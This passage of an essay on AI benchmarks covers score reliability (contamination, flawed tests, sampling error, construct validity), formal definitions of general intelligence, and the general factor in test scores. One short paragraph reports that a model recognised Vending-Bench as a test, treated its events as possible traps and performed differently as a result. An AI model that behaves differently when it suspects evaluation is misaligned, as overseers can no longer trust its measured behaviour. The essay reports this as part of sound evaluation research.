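| Humanity's Last Exam | 74.2% | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | — | Anthropic, via IT之家 |
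| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | — | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict | 41.7% | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | — | Anthropic, via Vellum |
| OSWorld 2.1, partial credit / strict | 89% / 55% | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | — | Anthropic, via thezvi |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67.6% | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | — | Anthropic, via thezvi |
| RoboDojo (simulated robot) | 64.9% | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | — | Anthropic, via Hindustan Times |
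| GDPx | 12% | best of the models tested, November 2026 | — | Kan and colleagues |

A dash beside a score means that no human score was reported with it. Most rows have a dash, which makes it hard to tell whether those scores are superhuman. A score of 97.6 percent on FrontierMath is very probably beyond any single mathematician, because the problems come from many specialities. A score of 67.6 percent on Terminal-Bench might be better or worse than a good engineer would get. Even the human scores that are available can be misleading. The specialists' 65 percent is for all of GPQA, whereas the Diamond questions are a subset on which the experts who checked them agreed with the answer key.

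The high scores also belong to different systems, so the table bears only on the reading of the claim in which each task may have a different winner. GDPx shows the same pattern within one benchmark. According to Kan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 leads in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads in biology and narrowly in software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra leads in materials science and in tasks where AI improves AI. Newer models are not better at everything, either. thezvi lists benchmarks on which Fable 5.2 scored below Opus 5.5, which came out seven weeks earlier.

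OSWorld scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. The same model on the same jobs gets 89 percent with partial credit and 55 percent without it. A gap of about this size would arise if every job had five parts and the model got each part right 89 percent of the time, independently of the others, because it would then finish $0.89^5 \approx 56$ percent of the jobs. The first number can make the benchmark look nearly saturated, but an employer who needs the whole job done will care more about the second. The scores for the older version are harder to compare, because Anthropic used changed task files and OpenAI used a subset that works without internet access.

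The GDPx result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that AI wins at everything people can score. The low scores are partly due to safety classifiers, filters that stop some models from answering dangerous requests. These lowered those models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the field concerned with making AI behave as intended). But Kan and colleagues don't list finance or law among the affected fields, and nearly every model scored exactly zero there. If experienced bankers and lawyers can do these tasks, which seems likely, then finance and law contain scored tasks that no current system does at a human level.

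GDPx came out on 2 November, before Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims new highs for GPT-6.2 Astra on two other tests. It scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, which covers multi-step professional work, and gained 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. These gains are solid, but much smaller than the gap between 12 percent and 100 percent.

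Robotics scores rose much faster. Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 percent on RoboDojo in September, and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent about ten weeks later. Anthropic says the newer model also improved on robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained on. It beat most, but not all, of the systems built specifically to control robots. Simulated robots don't have to deal with worn grippers or wet floors, so this is weak evidence about physical work. But it does count against the idea that language models can't learn anything about moving objects.

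### Errors, leaks and small samples

AI companies reported most of the scores in the table themselves. This doesn't make them wrong, but independent measurements can differ. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 57.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more* reports that Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, measured 53.3 percent. Fable's safety filters may explain some of the difference, since they send certain questions to a weaker model. A company's own score is sometimes the lower one. OpenAI reported 64.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, while the comparison at Fable 5.2's launch listed it at 68.1 percent.

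Rankings can also change when the set of tasks does. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard left out nine tasks in which Fable had handed over to another model. Including those nine could shift Fable's average by several points.

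Small differences in score are often within sampling error. If we treat the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 as a random sample of such work, Fable 5.2's score of 67.6 percent has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.676 \times 0.324 / 66} \approx 0.058$, or about 6 percentage points. Its success rate on work of this kind could plausibly be between 56 and 79 percent. Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent, less than one task behind.

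Faulty tasks are a more serious problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model reads the code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix, which hidden tests check. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

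The two faults push the score in opposite directions, and the second seems to matter. Since 59.4 percent of 138 is 82, at least 82 of the 500 problems had bad tests. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all the flawed ones would score 83.6 percent. A table in R&D World (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a score of 95.5 percent, so it must have passed the tests on at least 59 of the problems that OpenAI considered flawed. This doesn't prove memorising, because a flawed test rejects some correct solutions and accepts others, and a good model may guess what the test's author had in mind. But the roughly 12 points above 83.6 percent are hard to attribute to coding skill. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, in July 2026, and its table of scores for GPT-6 Astra two months later includes neither benchmark.

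FrontierMath had errors as well. In June 2026, its makers released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The score of 97.6 percent is for the corrected Tier 4, which has 43 problems, so those errors don't affect it. Earlier scores may have been too low.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra offer a rare chance to see how much contamination might affect scores. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra's training data might have described older flaws, OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws of the previous three months.

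| Model | ExploitBench | Version with flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Contamination could explain both drops, but so could a harder set of flaws or a stricter measure of success. Whatever the cause, Astra's lead over the older model grows from 21.5 points to 33.5, so the comparison between the two models is more trustworthy than the perfect score.

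A model can also recognise that it is taking a test. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending business and has to make as much money as it can. Fable 5.2 did badly. Andon Labs, quoted by thezvi, reports that the model recognised the benchmark, treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps, and took very few financial risks. It also paid 40 percent more for its stock. Such a low score might reflect poor business sense or reasonable suspicion that the business was fake.

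All these faults concern whether a score is accurate. A separate issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. The reviewers looked at how each benchmark defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks and drew claims from its results. Many benchmarks aimed to measure abstract qualities such as reasoning or safety, and about half of the definitions provided were contested. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to support comparisons between models.

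One of the review's examples is mathematics contests that forbid calculators, where the questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model that does well on them may do worse on the same kind of problem with large, awkward numbers, and a benchmark made only of contest questions would not reveal this. The review does not show that every such score is too high, since a vague definition can hide strengths as well as weaknesses. It also covers academic benchmarks only up to 2025, and several in the table are newer.

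GPQA is a milder case of the same problem. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues on its podcast that a model with a high GPQA score can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level, but that it is a mistake to conclude it can do a scientist's job. But his colleague Tom Adamczewski says that if somebody had told him in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than the ones that followed.

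### Which tasks become benchmarks

Wei noted that benchmarks seldom become popular if they are hard to score. People often support the claim about scores by pointing out that AI systems eventually beat every benchmark, but this record is subject to a selection effect as a result.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose 30 percent of measurable tasks are easy to score, and AI beats expert humans at 90 percent of those but only 20 percent of the rest. AI then wins at 41 percent of all measurable tasks ($0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2$). If nine out of ten benchmarks use tasks that are easy to score, AI wins on 83 percent of benchmarks ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2$). Somebody who looks only at benchmarks would think AI wins about twice as often as it does. Nobody knows the real proportions, but AI beating humans on every benchmark is clearly weaker evidence than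 AI beating them at every task would be.

The same filter applies to a collection of unsolved mathematics problems that Burnham also oversees. Each problem must be interesting and have a solution that a program can verify. He calls these constraints "somewhat unnatural" and says the hard part is finding problems that meet them. Most unsolved problems presumably don't, so they never enter the record.

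Critics of AI less often mention a second selection effect, because it weakens their case. People who build new benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail. Kan and colleagues describe how hard it is to make finance or cybersecurity tasks that the best models solve less than 20 percent of the time, and they complain that some popular benchmarks include unfair tasks as a short cut. A best score of 12 percent on GDPx therefore means that experts who looked for hard tasks could still find them, not that AI fails at 88 percent of professional work.

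Defenders of the argument from scores can reply that scores on hard tasks are rising quickly too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 17.6 to 52.9 percent between two models released four weeks apart, and nine months later it was 95 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, the highest score that Buntz (2025) found in December 2025, in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, was 41 percent, compared with 74.2 percent eleven months later, though the model may have had tools in only one of the two cases. When FrontierMath's original Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of it. In Adamczewski's MirrorCode benchmark, models rebuild existing programs without seeing the code. He meant it to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before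 he could release it.

This reply is right about difficulty. Low scores on new benchmarks have been a poor guide to AI's lasting limits, and the same caution applies to low scores on GDPx. But FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam all have answer keys, so AI's success on them shows that it can progress to harder tasks when those tasks are easy to score. It doesn't show much about tasks that are not easy to score.

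GDPval is better evidence for the defenders, because people judge the results. This OpenAI benchmark compares a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals 70.9 percent of the time, up from 38.8 percent for GPT-5. So AI can make rapid progress without an answer key. Burnham considers GDPval close to saturated, but he points out that its tasks are very self-contained. The model receives a clear request and the documents it needs, and usually returns a single document. Ease of scoring is apparently only one factor in how well AI does on a task. The task also has to be self-contained, and a lot of work isn't, because much of the job is finding out what somebody wants and which files matter.

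*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the normal work of Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. One small research organisation doesn't represent the whole economy, and its standard involves judgement. But if that standard counts as an agreed way to measure success, the result refutes the claim that AI already beats humans at every measurable objective, though not the claim that it soon will.

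## What makes a system narrow or general?

Leading AI models beat most people at many scored tasks but still fail at others. Whether that makes them narrow or general depends on how generality is defined. Researchers have defined it in at least four ways: as competence at many tasks, success across all possible environments, efficient learning, or consistent performance from easy tasks to hard ones.

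### Competence at many tasks

The most familiar idea is that a system is general if it is good at many things. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, turns this idea into a scheme that rates systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

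The scheme has five levels of performance. An Emerging system matches an unskilled human or does somewhat better. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A skilled adult is someone who has the relevant skill, so testers would compare an English-writing program only with people fluent in English.

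A narrow system reaches its performance level on a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. AlphaGo, for example, is a Virtuoso Narrow AI. A general system reaches its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI. These models were already Competent at short essays and simple coding, but a general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, which for these models was Emerging.

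The levels help explain how people can agree about what a machine does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that the models of 2023 were already AGI fits the Emerging level. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is closer to Virtuoso, three levels higher.

The main weakness is that nobody has agreed on which tasks to test or how many of them count as "most". Suppose a system reached the 95th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks but did worse than an unskilled person on the other 40. It would be an Expert AGI if "most" meant more than half, but not even an Emerging AGI if it meant 90. Morris and colleagues accept that an unambiguous rating needs a standard benchmark. They want it to contain tasks that people value, even if performance on them is harder to measure automatically, but such tasks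 seldom become benchmarks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they were objecting to classifying systems as either narrow or general. That scheme puts a program that plays two board games in the same narrow category as one that does a third of all office work.

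*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of cognitive abilities. The paper takes its list of these abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. Testers give the AI tasks adapted from human tests in ten areas. Each area is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

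| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving what is stored | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

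On this account, a system is narrow to the extent that its profile has gaps. Deep Blue would score close to zero. Even extraordinary strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another, because each area is capped at 10 points. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model would gain no points by solving research problems, but it would gain points by retaining what it learned last week. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and later models have overtaken it on many benchmarks, so its zero for storing new information may not apply to newer models.

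A total of 57 can suggest that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI, but this depends on how we combine the ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means adequacy in every area, because a severe deficiency in one usually impairs the whole. It varies an exponent $p$ in the average. If $s_i$ is the score in area $i$, as a fraction of full marks, the generalised mean is

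$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57 percent. A smaller $p$ gives low scores more weight. With $p = 0.5$, GPT-5's score falls to 49 percent and GPT-4's falls from 27 to 15 percent. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product, so a single zero makes the overall score zero.

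It is hard to say which average is right. People who lose the ability to form new memories may keep a normal IQ, but many can't hold a job or live alone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory is independent of AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weights and the pass mark themselves. It also finds the definition unclear about whether an AI qualifies if it has the abilities only when prompted.

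Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone may write new questions. This makes it harder to train a model for the test, but developers still know in advance the ten areas it covers.

### Success in every computable environment

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who later helped to write Levels of AGI, and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007 that needs no list of human abilities. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recounts that they condensed 70 existing definitions into one, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then took the widest range they could define mathematically, and called the result universal intelligence:

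$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a program that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess against a particular opponent is one example.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments, meaning all those that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that they never add up to more than 1.
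- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose the shortest program for one environment has 10 bits and the shortest program for another has 30. Success in the simpler environment then counts about a million times as much ($2^{20}$). Complicated environments far outnumber simple ones, so together they can still matter.

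A narrow agent earns reward in only a few environments. An agent's score rises as it succeeds in more environments, especially simple ones, and the definition sets no cutoff between narrow and general. If the shortest program that simulates chess has 1,000 bits, playing chess perfectly adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to the score, a decimal with about 300 zeros after the point.

Nobody can compute this score. The sum has infinitely many terms, and there is no general method for finding even a single weight. To be sure that a 30-bit program is the shortest for an environment, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will stop. Researchers can estimate the weights and test an agent on a sample of environments, but then the result depends on their choice of sample, as an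 ordinary benchmark result does.

The weights also depend on the programming language. In a language with a short command for chess, chess is one of the simplest environments. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of an environment's shortest program by no more than a fixed number of bits, which is the same for every environment. But even a 20-bit difference can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

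Chollet argues that any measure of intelligence needs a scope, a range of tasks that matter to whoever is measuring, and he rejects the idea of a single absolute scale. He also argues that the only scope people can sensibly assess at present is tasks relevant to humans.

### Efficiency of learning

Chollet himself defines intelligence by how a system acquires its skills. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, with an ability they could have used to learn many other things, so playing well is good evidence of a person's intelligence. Deep Blue's skill came mostly from its engineers, who worked out how a machine could play chess well and programmed it to do so. In Chollet's view, the intelligence was in their work rather than in the program.

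This is also his answer to the complaint that people change the standard whenever a machine meets it. He thinks skill was only ever a sign of the ability to learn. It is a reliable sign in people, but not in machines, because engineers have found other ways to produce skill.

In plain terms, he defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills, at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty and adaptation. With some subscripts left out, his formula is

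$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\right].$$

- $T$ is a task within the chosen scope, and Avg takes the average over all of these tasks.
- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value that the evaluator places on solving it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, a course of training that leads the system to solve the task, and $p_C$ is its probability.
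- $P$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- $E$ is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution.
- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that someone would still have to supply if they already had the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly.

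Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task. For both, $\omega_T$, $\theta_T$ and $p_C$ equal 1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and the priors are 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.4, the task contributes $0.5/(0.1+0.4) = 1$ to its intelligence. If the other needs 4.9, the task contributes only 0.1. Experience can exceed 1 because information counts again each time a slow learner fails to absorb it and needs it repeated.

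The formula shows how unlimited training data can produce skill without intelligence. Chollet gives the example of a program that stores situations in a table, each with a suitable action. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and copies the action. In a video game, developers can generate as many situations as they like. Once nearly everything that could happen closely resembles some entry in the table, the program will play superbly, even though it has not become any better at generalising.

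As the table grows, $E$ rises, and $GD$ falls because the training covers more of the test situations. The fraction therefore shrinks towards zero while the program's play improves. Developers can also increase skill through priors, by writing the right moves into the program themselves.

By this definition, a narrow system can learn only a small range of tasks, or needs a lot of information to learn each new one. In 2019, Chollet thought that neural networks generalised in much the same way as the table. His view predates the current language models, so it doesn't settle whether they also generalise that way. He designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles to test whether a system can learn new tasks from little information.

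Chollet's definition is as hard to compute as Legg and Hutter's, because priors, experience and generalisation difficulty all depend on the lengths of shortest programs. Nobody can work out what share of the solution to a legal problem was already present in a model trained on much of the internet. The evaluator also chooses the scope and the values $\omega_T$, as Chollet acknowledges.

Under Chollet's definition, a machine that could do every human job when it left the factory, without learning anything, would score close to zero. Many people would still call it generally intelligent, and its owners would hardly care how it got its skills. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when we only want a system to do a task as specified, but his definition matters when we want to know how the system will handle tasks that nobody specified.

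### Evenness from easy tasks to hard ones

Two systems can have the same average score even if one handles all the easy tasks and the other fails many of them. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) therefore splits general intelligence into capability, roughly how difficult a task an agent can do, and generality, how consistently it succeeds at easier tasks. This measure of generality applies to a single agent, whereas psychologists calculate the statistical general factor from the scores of a whole population.

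First the evaluator arranges the tasks by difficulty $h$. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent solves. Its capability $\Psi$, spread $S$ and generality $\Gamma$ are

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}.$$

Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with the same number of tasks at each level. Agent A solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Agent B solves half the tasks at each level. Both solve half of all tasks and have a capability of 5.

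For agent A, the integral of $h\,\psi(h)$ is $5^2/2 = 12.5$, so the spread is $\sqrt{25 - 25} = 0$ and the generality is infinite. For agent B, the integral is $0.5 \times 10^2/2 = 25$, so the spread is $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$ and the generality is 0.2. The table adds agent C, which solves only the harder half of the tasks. The last column rescales generality to a range of −1 to +1.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Generality | Rescaled |
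|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| B | half at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | everything above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

A benchmark that reported only the average would rank all three agents equally. Agent B might be a specialist that solves every problem about words and none about shapes. The measure would reveal this unevenness even if nobody had thought to divide the tasks into words and shapes. But agent B might instead be careless and get a random half of all the problems wrong, and the measure can't distinguish the two cases.

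Under this definition, an agent with maximum generality that solves a hard task also solves every easier one, so we can learn a great deal about it from one hard test. Success on hard tasks is much weaker evidence about agent B, and it is misleading about agent C. A high score on a difficult benchmark is therefore good evidence of wide ability only if we already have reason to think the system is general.

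Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 artificial systems continued series of letters. Two simple programs based on arithmetic progressions had high capability because they solved some difficult series that followed the right kind of pattern. But they were less general than most people because they failed on easy series with other patterns. In another test, simple reinforcement-learning programs had similar capability to humans and higher generality. Of 496 people who attempted mazes, about 13 percent had a rescaled generality below zero, meaning that they tended to fail more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones.

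The weakest point is that somebody has to choose the scale of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species, using two measures of how hard each flower was to classify. The most general program was a kind of decision tree under one measure and a support vector machine, a different type of classifier, under the other. The most capable program also changed with the measure.

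This problem is worse when we compare people with machines, because tasks that are easy for people, such as walking, have often been hard for computers. A model that solves research mathematics but fails at a child's puzzle has very uneven abilities if we rank tasks by how hard people find them. Some researchers call this pattern "strange intelligence". The same model might look more even if we ranked tasks by how much computation each solution takes.

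High generality can also mean very little. A program that solved only the most trivial tasks, and all of them, would have infinite generality.

### Two machines that divide the definitions

The definitions differ most clearly on two imaginary machines. One is an expert at every task its makers prepared it for but cannot learn anything new. The other starts with no knowledge and learns very quickly.

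| Definition | Expert that cannot learn | Quick learner with no knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Expert at most tasks, but lacks the required ability to learn new skills | No general level until it has learned enough |
| Ten-area profile | At most 90 points | Few points at first |
| Universal intelligence | Low reward in most environments that its makers did not foresee | High, if it learns early enough to collect most of the reward |
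| Efficiency of learning | Close to zero | High |
| Evenness over difficulty | High on a test of prepared tasks | Depends on when testers measure it |

Language models share features with both narrow and general systems. Their weights normally stay fixed after training, but they can often play a new game that a user explains in the prompt. People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same results about how general the models are, depending on whether they emphasize the models' wide range of skills or how the models acquired them.

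### Are people general?

All this assumes that generality is worth defining. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argues that even humans aren't general and that AI researchers should give up generality as a goal. On this view, evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and they feel general only because they can't perceive their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, but he is good at chess only by human standards.

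Chollet accepts much of this. He notes that people are poor at multiplying 10-digit numbers and can hardly solve puzzles about shapes in four dimensions. They are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest algorithms. He concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that "general in a limited sense" is a contradiction.

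They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. In their view, the definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Chollet are inconsistent because both tie generality to humans. They consider Levels of AGI and universal intelligence infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform well on so many tasks.

Part of their case for infeasibility is the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem covers algorithms that search for a good solution by trying one possibility after another without repeating any. For any two such algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

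$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2).$$

Here $f$ is a problem, which assigns a value to every possible solution, and $d$ is the list of values that the algorithm finds in its first $m$ tries. The sum covers every possible $f$. The theorem therefore means that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, no better than blind guessing.

Suppose three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. If we open them from left to right, we find a 1 on the first try in four cases, on the second in two and on the third in one, and in the last case there is none to find. We get the same numbers if we open them in any other order. Now suppose the 1s always come first, so the only possible fillings are 100, 110 and 111. Searching from the left then succeeds on the first try every time, while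 searching from the right takes two tries on average.

The theorem depends on the assumption that every possible problem counts equally. Most of these problems have no pattern, so nothing an algorithm finds out helps it choose its next try. Chollet also uses the theorem, but he points out that the problems we meet in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't meet the assumption either, because it gives simple environments more weight. So the theorem rules out a learner that is good at everything, but not one that is good at nearly everything people care about.

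Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system with limited energy and computing power should do better at a task if it spends them all on that task. AlphaFold, for example, made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built it to do that. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share some structure, but it can also make a system worse at each of them. Even if a specialist always beats a generalist at the specialist's own task, the generalist might still beat every human at it.

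Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had already replied to LeCun in December 2025, in a post on X that Goldfeder and colleagues cite. He wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every computable environment, and nobody claims that humans do. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" because he thinks they could learn anything computable if they had enough time, memory and data, as an idealised computer known as a Turing machine could.

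Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a good answer to the claim about Turing machines, because what a system could do with unlimited resources reveals little about how intelligent it is. An old home computer could also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent.

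But Hassabis is right to separate "general" from "universal". If being general meant handling every possible problem, nothing would be general, and the word would be useless for comparing a person with Deep Blue. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb but couldn't survive on Venus, and we can still reasonably call some people fitter than others. Generality can also be a matter of degree, as it is in several of the formal definitions.

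Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, which avoids having to test an endless list of them. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but his also controls for prior knowledge, which speed alone does not. A system that has practised many similar tasks will learn the next one faster, and a system with more computing power may too. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify which tasks are useful, so evaluators would still have to choose what to test.

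SAI would also be broad. An intelligence that can learn to beat humans at anything they do would have a wider range than any person, and most people would probably call it general. The practical disagreement is about whether one system should have all these skills. Goldfeder and colleagues think that different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry, and that engineers should combine specialists where necessary. They would accept a separate superhuman system for each task, as long as new systems could learn their tasks quickly.

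## Do high scores on many tests reflect one general ability?

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, so a model's score in mathematics is a good predictor of its scores in law and programming. If each skill depended on a separate ability, these scores would be largely unrelated. The correlation is probably the best statistical argument that something general lies behind them. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago, and they still disagree about what causes it.

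### The general factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, was responsible. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that people's scores on a wide range of tests have an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The general factor accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in performance.

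The factor is not just an accident of which tests psychologists choose. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that separately built sets of tests produce versions of *g* that correlate above 0.95, and that *g* predicts education, job performance and health. But he distinguishes this statistical summary from a single mental capacity that makes the scores correlate. Test scores can produce *g* even if no such capacity exists. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test might draw on many small abilities, and that any two tests would correlate because they shared many of them. In a newer theory, abilities help one another grow. For example, reading improves a child's vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

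Finding a general factor also doesn't show how able the test-takers are. Researchers have found one in dogs, deer and mice. Gignac and a colleague have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" in this statistical sense, which means a group of rather weak AI systems could have it.

### Extracting a factor from three tests

The usual method is principal component analysis. We first rescale each test's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first principal component is then the weighted sum of these scores that varies most across test-takers, given that the squared weights must add up to 1.

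Suppose there are three tests and every pair correlates at 0.7. The correlation matrix is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.7 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 1 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 0.7 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No test stands out, so the best weights are equal, at $1/\sqrt{3}$ each. If $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the rescaled scores, the variance of the first component is

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{z_1+z_2+z_3}{\sqrt{3}}\right) = \frac{3 + 2(0.7+0.7+0.7)}{3} = 2.4.$$

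The eigenvalues of $R$ are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The total variance of the three tests is 3, so the first component accounts for 2.4/3 = 80 percent of it and the other two account for 10 percent each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for a third.

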